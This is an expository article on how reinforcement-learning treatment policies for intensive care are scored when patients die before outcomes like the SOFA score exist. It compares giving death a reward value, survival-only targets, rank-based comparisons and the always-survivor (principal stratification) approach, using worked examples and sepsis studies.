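# Scoring AI treatment policies in intensive care when patients die: the always-survivor value function

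## Learned treatment policies and outcomes that death leaves undefined

The always-survivor value function scores medical treatment policies when some patients die before anyone can record the outcome of interest. A treatment policy, which statisticians also call a dynamic treatment regime, is a rule that picks the next treatment from what clinicians know about the patient so far. Its value is the average outcome if clinicians followed it. Researchers derive such policies from hospital records with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. Intensive care is a common setting because the units record so much data and treatment changes by the hour, but many of the patients die. A patient who dies on Monday has no kidney function on Wednesday, so the average of Wednesday's kidney function over all patients is undefined. The always-survivor value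 function averages only over the patients who would live under every treatment option considered, though statisticians disagree about whether that is the right average.

### From a hospital stay to a policy

Many of the studies use MIMIC-III, a free database of intensive care records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adult patients between 2001 and 2012. Their records include vital signs charted about once an hour, laboratory results, drugs, fluids and clinicians' notes. The median stay in intensive care was 2.1 days, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death in the hospital. The database relies on a US Social Security file for deaths after discharge.

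Reinforcement learning requires these records to be arranged into states, actions and outcomes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, up to twenty per stay. Each step has a state, which summarizes 47 recorded features such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and an action by the clinician. The action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, so there are 25 possible actions. The outcome in this study was whether the patient lived. A policy here is a function that takes the patient's history, or the state used in its place,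 and returns one of the 25 actions.

The choice of summary can greatly change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. When they reran the sorting from different random starting points, with the same patients and learning algorithm, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A policy learned from such records needs checking before anyone acts on it, and checking it requires a definition of what makes one policy better than another.

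### Value and off-policy evaluation

The definition uses potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a patient would have under each treatment, whether or not the patient received it. Suppose Y(1) is a patient's organ function some days later with mechanical ventilation, and Y(0) is the function without it. The effect of ventilation on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes this effect, because each patient either went on the ventilator or did not. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Herbert, Kasza and Bø, 2018, *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up*). A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect from the difference between the two arms' mean outcomes, because chance makes the arms alike at the start.

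For a policy π, let Y(π) be the outcome a patient would have if π chose every treatment. The value of the policy is

V(π) = E[Y(π)],

where E stands for the average over the patient population.

The direct way to estimate V(π) is to treat many patients according to the policy and average their outcomes. Hospitals cannot responsibly do that with an untested policy learned from old records, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data that other decision-makers produced, in this case clinicians. Its three basic forms are easiest to follow for a single decision, where X is the patient's record, A is the treatment the clinician chose, and Y is the outcome.

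Outcome regression uses a model m(x, a) to predict the outcome from the patient's record x and the treatment a. For every patient, whatever treatment the clinician gave, the analyst predicts the outcome under the treatment the policy would have picked, and averages these predictions. With repeated decisions, the analyst works backwards from the last one, using the prediction at each decision as the outcome to predict at the one before it. The estimates tend to be stable, but their accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

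Inverse probability weighting uses no outcome model at all. The analyst keeps the patients whose clinician happened to do what the policy would have done, and weights each of them by one over the probability of that choice. Suppose clinicians ventilate one in four patients with a certain kind of record, and the policy would ventilate all of them. Each ventilated patient then counts four times, once for himself and three times for similar patients who went without. With repeated decisions the weight becomes a product over the steps of the stay,

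w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks the action taken at step t in that state, and b(aₜ | sₜ) the probability that clinicians pick it. Machine learning researchers know this as importance sampling.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For each patient it takes

m(X, π(X)) + 1{A = π(X)} × (Y − m(X, A)) / e(X, A),

where e(X, A) is the probability that clinicians choose treatment A for a patient with record X, and the indicator 1{A = π(X)} equals one when clinician and policy agree and zero otherwise. The first term is the regression prediction. The second looks at how far the model missed for patients on whom clinician and policy agree, and scales those misses up to the whole population. If the outcome model is right, the misses average out to zero, and if the probabilities are right, the scaled misses cancel the model's error. So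 one correct model out of two is enough.

All of these estimates can be badly wrong on real records. If a policy always picks a single action at each step, every stay in which the clinician departed from it even once gets zero weight, and over a dozen or more steps nearly every stay includes a departure. In the sepsis data, where a survivor scored up to +100 and a death down to −100, Gottesman and colleagues found that the plainer weighted estimates had a spread many orders of magnitude larger than that range. An estimate from a fitted model varied far less but was far too optimistic. It put the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require that nobody die and that stays also become shorter, although 21% of the patients had died.

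The methods also share two requirements. The records must contain every factor that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, and clinicians must sometimes have made the choice the policy would make. Gottesman and colleagues found that when the second requirement was not met, their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so minimal treatment, which clinicians had rarely tried, looked better by default.

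These are problems of estimation. V(π) itself was well defined, because the outcome was survival and every patient either lives or dies. It is no longer well defined once Y is an outcome that exists only for living patients.

### An outcome only the living have

A treatment policy should often aim at more than survival, because patients and doctors also care about the state survivors are in. Intensive care clinicians usually measure that state with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the score to a 1994 meeting of European intensive care specialists at Versailles. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. Points for the brain, for example,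 range from 0 for a fully alert patient to 4 for one who scores below 6 on the Glasgow Coma Scale. Clinicians compute the total once a day from the worst readings of the previous 24 hours.

The SOFA score was designed to describe the course of organ failure, not to predict death, according to Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*. The scale has no value for death, and even the maximum score of 24 describes a living patient with six failing organs. The recent revision has no value for death either. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, updated the thresholds and the list of organ supports using records of 3.34 million patient encounters, but kept the six organ systems and the 0 to 4 points for each. In those records 8.1% of patients died in intensive care, ranging from 4.5% to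 20.5% across the ten groups of hospitals. Any study that uses a later SOFA score as its outcome will therefore have no score for patients who die before it is measured.

*Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2025) proposed the always-survivor value for repeated decisions. Its analysis of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III used ventilation as the treatment and the SOFA score at the end of two 24-hour periods as the outcome, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Of these patients, 15% die and have no score at 48 hours. Y(π) is undefined for them, so its average over all patients is also undefined.

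### Censoring and truncation by death

A blank cell in a spreadsheet looks the same whether the patient died before her score could be measured, nobody drew the blood, or the hospital lost track of her. Park and colleagues separate death from dropout with two indicators at each time point, one for whether the patient dropped out of the data and one for whether she was alive. Dropping out is censoring, which means the outcome exists but nobody recorded it, while death before the measurement is truncation by death, which means there is no outcome to record.

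Official guidance for clinical trials now includes this distinction and asks researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, explain that calling a value missing implies that somebody could have collected it. Researchers therefore deal with missing data in the statistical analysis, but decide how to handle death when they define the estimand, because that choice changes the question the study asks.

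Outcomes missing because patients died and outcomes missing for patients still alive can both be common in the same study. In *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) re-examined a trial of radiotherapy in 686 patients whose cancer had spread and was pressing on the spinal canal. At eight weeks, 248 patients had a recorded quality-of-life score, 171 were alive without one, and 267 had died.

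The standard remedy for missing values is imputation, in which the analyst fills each blank with plausible values from similar patients who do have a record. For the 171 living patients, the imputed values estimate something real, because each patient had some quality of life that week that a questionnaire would have shown. The same software also produces values for the 267 dead, who had no quality of life that week to estimate. Pham and colleagues explain that these values instead estimate what the patient's health would have been if the patient had not died. They add that this may not be well defined, especially in cancer trials, because nobody can say how the death would have been avoided. A patient kept alive by a better drug would have a different score from one who was never so ill in the first place. Herbert and colleagues advise against imputing for the dead altogether.

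Weighting can lead to the same problem. To correct for censoring, analysts often give extra weight to patients who resemble those lost to follow-up. Park and colleagues object that researchers also apply this correction to deaths. Survivors then stand in for similar patients who died, so the analysis estimates outcomes for a hospital where no one dies.

Some trials treat scores that are undefined because the patient died differently from scores that are missing for other reasons. The protocol *Early administration of Vitamin C in patients with sepsis or septic shock* assigns the maximum SOFA score of 24 to patients who die and imputes missing scores only for those who live. Another, *Remote ischemic conditioning in septic shock (RECO-Sepsis)*, averages each patient's daily scores up to day four or the day of death, so every patient is included. Neither method imputes organ function after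 death, but the first requires a judgment about how many SOFA points death should count for. Under the second, a patient who dies on the first day with a score of 12 counts the same as one who survives the whole period with a score of 12 every day.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, preferred to record a dead patient's outcome as an asterisk rather than a number. He had met the problem in the early 1990s as a consultant on a drug trial for ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons. The outcome was lung capacity after two years, but many patients died before then, and the analysts were trying to treat their measurements as missing data. He argued that putting a number on death requires an exchange rate between death and poor health, which nobody has and which may differ between patients.

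### Four groups of patients

If the asterisks stay, we next need to determine which patients have a real outcome under each treatment. Survival also has potential outcomes. Let S(1) be 1 if a patient would live with treatment and 0 if not, and let S(0) be the same without treatment. The pair divides patients into four groups, or principal strata, which *A matching framework for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) defines as follows.

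| Principal stratum | With treatment | Without treatment | Outcome exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | live | live | either way |
| Protected patients | live | die | only with treatment |
| Harmed patients | die | live | only without treatment |
| Never-survivors | die | die | never |

Only always-survivors have both a Y(1) and a Y(0), so only for them does the difference between the two exist.

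A patient's survival does not show that they are an always-survivor, because their stratum also depends on what would have happened under the other treatment. Treated survivors are a mixture of always-survivors and protected patients, and untreated survivors are a mixture of always-survivors and harmed patients. Treated patients who die are either never-survivors or harmed patients, and untreated patients who die are either never-survivors or protected patients.

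The strata are useful because treatment does not move patients between them. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024) describes membership among the always-survivors as fixed at baseline, much like age and sex. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) notes that no policy can change the survival rate of always-survivors, which is 1, or of never-survivors, which is 0. A policy can therefore change survival only among protected and harmed patients.

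### A thousand patients

In a simple example, doctors decide once whether to ventilate each of 1,000 intensive care patients. Higher scores mean better organ function later. We assume ventilation never kills anyone who would otherwise live, so there are no harmed patients.

| Stratum | Patients | Mean function if ventilated | Mean function if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 500 | 60 | 70 |
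| Protected patients | 200 | 30 | none (they die) |
| Never-survivors | 300 | none (they die) | none (they die) |

Ventilation costs the always-survivors 10 points. It also saves 200 lives, although the patients it saves are in poor shape.

One way to compare two policies is by the mean function of their survivors. If clinicians ventilate everyone, 700 patients live, and their mean function is (500 × 60 + 200 × 30) / 700, or 51.4. If they ventilate no one, 500 live, with a mean of 70. The difference is 18.6 points, nearly twice the harm that ventilation does to any group in the table.

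Of the 18.6-point difference, 10 points are the real effect on the always-survivors. The other 8.6 arise because two-sevenths of the ventilated survivors are protected patients, who score 30 points below the always-survivors, and two-sevenths of 30 is 8.6. Without ventilation, those 200 protected patients die and drop out of the average. The survivors' average is E[Y(π) | S(π) = 1], and the condition S(π) = 1 selects a different set of people for each policy. A causal effect has to compare the same people under two treatments, but 51.4 is the average for the 700 people who survive with ventilation, while 70 is the average for the 500 who survive without it.

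Imputation does not solve this problem. The crudest form replaces each missing value with the survivors' mean. Under the policy of ventilating no one, this gives a mean function of 70 for all 1,000 patients, including 300 who would have died with or without ventilation.

A policy search that maximised the survivors' average would favour letting patients die if their survival lowered that average. If a clinician could recognise the strata and ventilated only the 200 protected patients, those patients would live, the 500 always-survivors would keep their 70 points, and the mean among the 700 survivors would be (500 × 70 + 200 × 30) / 700, or 58.6. If the 200 were left to die, the mean would be 70. Anyone who thinks life at a function of 30 is better than death would rank the two policies the other way round.

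Comparing survivors at least gets the direction of the effect right in this example, but it can get it wrong in others. In an example Rubin invented, a drug raises quality of life from 700 to 900 among always-survivors, who make up 20% of the population. Another 40% are protected patients who score 600 on the drug, 20% are harmed patients who would score 800 without it, and the rest die regardless. Survivors average 700 on the drug and 750 off it, so the drug appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises it by 200 for the only patients who have a score either way.

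The same problem can arise in real trials. Lambden and colleagues warn that leaving the dead out of a SOFA comparison may favour the arm in which more patients died, and they cite CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis and lung injury. The review *Vitamin C for sepsis* reports that 29.8% of the 84 patients on vitamin C died, against 46.3% of the 83 on placebo, yet the change in SOFA score over 96 hours differed by only 0.10 points. The SOFA analysis left out patients who died. If vitamin C kept some very sick patients alive, their high scores counted in its average, while similar patients on placebo died and were left out, which could have hidden an improvement in everyone else. However, it is very uncertain whether vitamin C saved lives. In a later trial of 862 patients, slightly more died on vitamin C (35.4%) than on placebo (31.6%), a difference well within chance, so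 the first trial's gap in mortality may have been luck.

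## The view that death should be scored in the reward

Researchers who learn treatment policies from intensive care records have mostly avoided the undefined average by giving death a number. Reinforcement learning requires one in any case. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward is a number for each step of a patient's stay, and the stays that end in death need a total too. If the outcome is organ function Y, and a death counts as d points on the same scale, the value of a policy becomes

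V(π) = P(lives under π) × E[Y(π) | lives under π] + P(dies under π) × d.

There is a good case for scoring death in the reward. Death matters more to patients and their families than any laboratory result, so the score should include it. When death has a score, every patient has a score under every policy, so two policies are always compared on the same people. As long as d is below the scores of the sickest survivors, a policy cannot raise its value by letting the sickest patients die. Hospital records show who died, so nobody has to guess who would have lived under a treatment they never received, and the usual methods of off-policy evaluation apply unchanged. A doctor deciding whether to ventilate a patient does not know whether that patient will live, so it seems right to judge her decision by what happens to all such patients, including those who die.

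### Survival as the only reward

A well-known example is the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They learned the policy from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. Like Gottesman and colleagues, they used four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations. The states were 750 clusters of patient measurements, plus two end states, death and discharge. They counted how often each treatment moved patients from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward in the resulting model.

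The reward was zero until the end of the stay, when it was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The test records lacked 90-day survival, so the outcome there was survival to hospital discharge. Each step of delay reduced a reward by 1%, so a death 72 hours away counted about 83% as much as an immediate one.

In this design the size of the penalty for death doesn't affect which policy is best. If a share p of patients survive, the average reward, ignoring the discount, is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. The policy with the highest average is therefore the one with the most survivors, and the same would be true if the rewards were +1 and −1. Because the reward depends only on whether patients survive, nobody has to decide how bad death is compared with other outcomes.

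On the test records, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' decisions, though researchers dispute in later re-analyses how much such estimates can show. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended.

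However, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, on the grounds that these doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. The records did not label such cases, so the researchers looked for patients who had been on vasopressors, came off them by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours. Excluding them is sensible, because otherwise the algorithm would learn from decisions that had a different aim. But it means that a reward based only on survival did not fit some of the patients who died. The rule also uses death to decide who is excluded, so if a doctor stopped the drug too early and the patient died as a result, that patient may be missing from the data as well.

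### Rewards along the way

When the only reward comes at the end, the algorithm has to work out which of a dozen or more decisions affected the outcome. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, consider a reward for survival alone simpler and harder to get wrong, but point out that it requires more data and gives noisier estimates of a policy's value. It also excludes secondary aims.

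One research group tried it both ways in the same year. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, gave +15 for surviving the hospital stay, −15 for dying and nothing in between. They estimated that their best policy could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7%. In a second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) kept the final ±15 and added a smaller reward at every four-hour step:

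r = −0.025 × 1{SOFA unchanged and above 0} − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so one step's change in lactate can never add or subtract more than 2 points.

They chose small coefficients so that these rewards would not outweigh the final one. This works well for the SOFA score. Ignoring the discount, the changes over a stay add up to the last score minus the first, so even a patient who goes from 0 to 24 loses only 3 points, while the final reward differs by 30 points between survival and death. In the lactate term, rises and falls do not always cancel. If a patient's lactate jumps by 5 units in one step, the term subtracts 2 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next five steps, the term adds about 1.5 points each time. Lactate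 is back where it started, but the patient has gained 5.6 points, which is more than the SOFA term subtracts for the complete failure of all six organ systems.

Riachi and colleagues describe potential-based shaping, a way to avoid such accidents. The designer picks any function Φ of the patient's state, such as an estimate of the chance of survival, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is zero once the stay is over, the discounted sum of these additions is −Φ at the first state, which no policy can change. The best policy therefore stays the same, though it may be easier to find. The rewards in the second paper do not have this form.

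This leaves two ways to understand a reward for better organ function. If the reward has the potential-based form, it only helps the algorithm find the policy with the most survivors, and organ function has no value of its own. Otherwise, the reward changes which policy is best, and its coefficients set how much an improvement in organ function counts relative to a death. Raghu and colleagues wanted the first kind, since they describe their objective as survival. Someone who cares about the condition of survivors for its own sake needs the second kind, with the right coefficients.

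Other researchers have used predicted risk instead of organ scores. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to predict a patient's probability of death, f, from the latest measurements. The reward for each step was the fall in the log-odds of death, log(f / (1 − f)), and ranged from −3 to 3. They used log-odds because the probabilities varied little. If we again ignore the discount, the rewards over a whole stay add up to the drop in log-odds between the first prediction and the last.

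But a drop in log-odds is not proportional to lives saved. Cutting a patient's risk from 20% to 10% earns 0.81 points, and cutting another's from 2% to 1% earns 0.70. The rewards are similar, but the first change would save ten lives per hundred such patients and the second would save one. The formula also has no term for death itself, only for the predicted risk of it. Riachi and colleagues add that the network was trained on patients treated by clinicians, so its predictions may be wrong for patients treated by a different policy.

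Another 2018 study, *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, used the level of the log-odds as a penalty at each step, summed over the patient's future. When a patient's risk is above 50%, the log-odds are positive, so each further step alive adds to the penalty. Taken alone, this sum would score an early death as better than a late one for the sickest patients. According to the study, clinicians have written rather little about what sepsis treatment should optimise, which may be why the reward designs differ so much.

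### Starting vasopressin in septic shock

The choice of weights also matters in recent work. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, examined when, if at all, to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. The patients had septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the policy chooses whether to start vasopressin. The researchers learned the policy from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Their reward was a weighted combination of death in hospital and changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

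The learned policy would give vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also start vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. In hours when clinicians did what the policy would have done, the odds of death were 19% lower after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

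Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, question the reward weights, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point for a reduction in norepinephrine. Nobody had calibrated these numbers against evidence, though they look reasonable to a clinician. The small rewards can add up over a stay until they outweigh the penalty for a death. If we ignore the discount, twenty hourly reductions in norepinephrine would cancel that penalty.

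A policy rewarded for lower doses of norepinephrine can earn points by replacing some of that drug with vasopressin, whether or not the patient is better off. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite trials in which vasopressin allowed clinicians to use less norepinephrine. This incentive may partly explain why the policy recommends vasopressin for almost everyone, although the study did not test that explanation.

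Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights on all parts of the reward, and the link between following the policy and lower mortality was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, and suggest the opposite check, with death weighted so heavily that the other rewards can never outweigh it. Without that check, we can't tell how much the policy's treatment choices depend on their effect on survival.

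Randomised trials also suggest caution. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that drugs of this type reduce the risk of death by about 5%, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. OVISS found a larger benefit, but for the timing of the drug, and better timing could plausibly help more than the drug does on average. A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is now testing the timing directly, according to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*. Hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin early and waiting until the dose of other vasopressors is four times as high. The primary outcome is death within 28 days, which doesn't require weighing death against anything else.

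### What a death is worth

The weights matter because changing the number for death can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, ventilation saves 200 protected patients, who then have a function of 30, and lowers the function of 500 always-survivors from 70 to 60. The other 300 die either way. If death is worth d points, the value of ventilating everyone is

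(500 × 60 + 200 × 30 + 300d) / 1,000 = 36 + 0.3d,

and the value of ventilating no one is

(500 × 70 + 500d) / 1,000 = 35 + 0.5d.

Ventilating everyone is better than ventilating no one when d is below 5 and worse when d is above 5. The two are equal when d is 5. The table also includes a policy that ventilates only the protected patients, which has a value of 41 + 0.3d.

| Worth of a death (d) | Ventilate everyone | Ventilate no one | Ventilate only protected patients |
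|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 6 | −15 | 11 |
| 0 | 36 | 35 | 41 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 39 | 40 | 44 |
| 30 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

At the break-even value of d, the total gain from ventilation equals the total loss. Each of the 200 lives saved adds 30 − d points. The always-survivors lose 10 points each, or 5,000 in total, which is 25 points per life saved. The gain therefore covers the loss only if death scores at least 25 points below a life at a function of 30, which means d must be 5 or lower. If the always-survivors lost 12 points each, the break-even value would be 0, and if they lost 2 points each, it would be 25.

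Somebody who sets d at 10 still thinks that life at a function of 30 is much better than death, but he would let 200 patients die because he thinks the losses to the other 500 add up to more. Many people would reject that conclusion, and they can avoid it by choosing a lower d. Scoring death at zero is as much a choice as any other value, and so is giving the dead the maximum SOFA score of 24, as the vitamin C protocol mentioned earlier does.

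The last column shows that d matters less when a policy can tell patients apart. Ventilating only the protected patients is better than ventilating everyone at any value of d, and better than ventilating no one when d is below 30. Most of the conflict between saving lives and protecting organ function comes from treating different patients the same way. No real policy can identify the protected patients with certainty, so some conflict will remain.

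### Counting time alive

A target based only on survival avoids having to choose how many points of organ function a death should equal. The simplest is t-year survival, P(T(π) > t), where T(π) is the time of death under the policy. The AI Clinician used this kind of target, with t set to 90 days. Another is the restricted mean survival time, E[min(T(π), L)], which is the average time alive up to some limit L. If a policy postpones a patient's death from day 2 to day 80, survival at 90 days does not change, but the patient's survival time within those 90 days rises by 78 days.

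Rhodes, Davidian and Lu (2024), in *Estimation of optimal treatment regimes with electronic medical record data*, developed a target of this type and applied it to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Earlier methods usually rewarded each decision with the time the patient lived until the next one, so the rewards added up to the patient's survival time. Rhodes and colleagues reward each decision with all the time the patient has left, called the residual life, because they consider it easier for clinicians to interpret. The value of a policy is then

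V(π) = E[Σₖ (min{T(π), L} − τₖ)],

where τₖ is the time of decision k and the sum covers every decision the patient lives to reach.

The policy that scores highest on this target may not be the one with the longest average survival. If doctors make one decision a day, a patient who lives for three days scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, one who lives for one day scores 1, and one who lives for five days scores 15. Suppose everyone lives three days under one policy, while under another half the patients live one day and half live five. Average survival is three days under both, but the first policy averages a score of 6 and the second averages 8. Adding up residual life therefore rewards accepting a risk of earlier death for a chance of longer life, which some patients might want and others might not.

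None of these survival targets accounts for the condition of the survivors. In the 1,000-patient example, ventilating everyone is the best policy under all of them, provided that the protected patients live longer when ventilated and nobody else's survival changes. That would still be true if ventilation lowered each always-survivor's score by 60 points instead of 10.

### Ranking death last

Rankings seem to offer a way to include both death and organ function without a value for d. The analyst only needs to accept that death is worse than any score a living patient can have. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Ortholand, Lee and Bind, 2026) reviews several estimands that work this way. They compare a patient's composite outcomes under two treatments by ranking survival above death, better function above worse if the patient would survive under both, and later death above earlier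 if the patient would die under both.

The survival-incorporated median is the score of the middle patient when all the patients on a treatment are ranked from worst to best, with the dead at the bottom. It can be calculated separately for each policy, and it requires no number for death as long as fewer than half the patients die. Ortholand and colleagues also define a related estimand, the median of the composite outcome, which is the median of the patients' individual treatment effects. The effect counts as plus infinity for a protected patient and minus infinity for a harmed one. The two medians can lead to different conclusions, and the second can be infinite if treatment saves or kills enough people.

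A median still involves a judgment about death, because choosing to compare the middle patient partly replaces choosing a value for d. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose everyone in a stratum has the stratum's average score. The 400th patient from the bottom has a function score of 30 if everyone is ventilated and is dead if no one is, so ventilation looks better at that rank. The 600th has a score of 60 with ventilation and 70 without, so ventilation looks worse there. When no one is ventilated, the median falls exactly on the border between the living and the dead, and one more death or survival would decide the comparison.

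Pairwise comparisons use everyone's rank instead of one patient's. One version, which Ortholand and colleagues prefer, is the share of patients who would do better with treatment than without, counting ties as half. In the example, 200 patients do better with ventilation, 500 do worse and 300 tie (if ventilation does not change when they die), so the result is 35%, below the 50% that would mean no difference. The win ratio instead compares each treated patient with each untreated one. It is the number of pairs in which the treated patient does better divided by the number in which the untreated patient does better. The ventilated patient does better in 35% of pairs and worse in 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.7.

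Both results favour ventilating no one, and they would be the same if each always-survivor lost only one point from ventilation, because these methods count a one-point loss as a full loss, just as they count a death. Although they rank death as the worst outcome, they can recommend letting 200 people die to spare 500 others a barely noticeable decline. They implicitly give death a very low weight relative to such a decline, even though the analyst never chose that weight.

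The two kinds of comparison can disagree. Suppose three patients would score 10, 20 and 30 without a treatment. The treatment raises the first to 20 and the second to 30, and kills the third. Two of the three patients are better off, but if every treated patient is compared with every untreated one, the treated patient does better in three of the nine pairs and worse in four. Ortholand and colleagues call such reversals Hand's paradox.

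When there are many policies to choose from, there may also be no best one by win ratio. Suppose that under policy A, a third of patients score 20, a third 40 and a third 90. Under policy B, a third die, a third score 60 and a third 80. Under policy C, the thirds score 30, 50 and 70. If we compare randomly chosen patients from each pair of policies, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability five in nine. An algorithm that looked for the policy with the best win ratio could keep switching between policies without settling on one. An average with a fixed d always ranks policies consistently, which is an advantage for learning them.

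### Patients who would rather die

The methods described so far all treat death as worse than any kind of survival, or leave the analyst to say how much worse. Ortholand and colleagues object that some patients may reasonably prefer a shorter life in better health to a longer one with severe disability. They are writing about chronic, fatal diseases such as ALS, but intensive care patients can face a similar choice, and doctors sometimes withdraw treatment because they judge it futile. If a patient would rather die than live on in a certain condition, giving a policy +100 for keeping her alive in it rewards an outcome she doesn't want. Ortholand and colleagues therefore prefer to report survival time and the effect on always-survivors separately.

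A single summary can also hide a conflict between the two effects. In one of their simulated trials, a treatment improved function but made patients die sooner. The pairwise comparison favoured the treatment at the early visits, when few patients had died, but went against it later as deaths accumulated. The result at any one visit did not reveal that the treatment was improving function while shortening survival.

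Defenders of scoring death can reply that a policy has to make the trade-off anyway. A research paper can report two effects and leave readers to weigh them, but a treatment policy must either ventilate a patient or not. In the example, a hospital that ventilates everyone is acting as if d were below 5, and one that ventilates no one is acting as if d were above 5, even if no one there has thought about it. Scoring death makes the number explicit, so other people can at least object to it.

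I find this reply convincing as an argument for making a trade-off, but it does not justify using the same one for everybody.

One patient may score death at −50 and another at 20, and in the 1,000-patient example they would want different policies. The learned policies described above cannot account for this because their inputs, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and past treatment, do not include the patient's preferences. A hospital could ask patients or their families how they would score death and use a policy learned with that value of d. Researchers could also publish the break-even value, as in the example, so that readers only have to decide whether they would score death above or below it.

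Riachi and colleagues describe putting off the choice by keeping several rewards separate. The algorithm discards a treatment only if another is better on every reward, and the clinician chooses among the rest. They cite a study that used this approach to decide when to order blood tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure, with separate rewards for the information gained, the cost, changes in treatment and the SOFA score. For policies that affect survival, though, separate rewards solve only part of the problem. Survival can have its own reward, but the reward for organ function still needs a value for patients who die.

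## The view that policies should be scored among always-survivors: one treatment decision

Scoring a policy only among always-survivors requires no value for death, because these patients would survive under every treatment considered. The idea predates learning policies from hospital records. In *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016) credit the epidemiologist James Robins with proposing, in 1986, to estimate a treatment's average effect among people who would survive with or without it. Zehavi and Nevo also list Robins among the critics of using the idea in practice, and its main advocates have been statisticians who took it up later.

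### Origins and argument

Frangakis and Rubin (2002) made the idea part of a general theory, principal stratification. In many studies treatment can affect something else before anyone measures the outcome, such as survival or whether patients take their pills. If researchers group patients by what they observe of it, the comparison between treatments is no longer fair, because treatment has already helped decide who is in which group. Frangakis and Rubin instead grouped patients by what would happen with treatment and what would happen without it. Treatment cannot change that pair, so any average difference between treated and untreated outcomes within a group is an effect of treatment. For survival, this gives the four principal strata described earlier. The effect among always-survivors is the survivor average causal effect,

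SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1].

Zhang and Rubin (2003) applied the theory to outcomes truncated by death and worked out the range of effects among always-survivors that is consistent with a given dataset.

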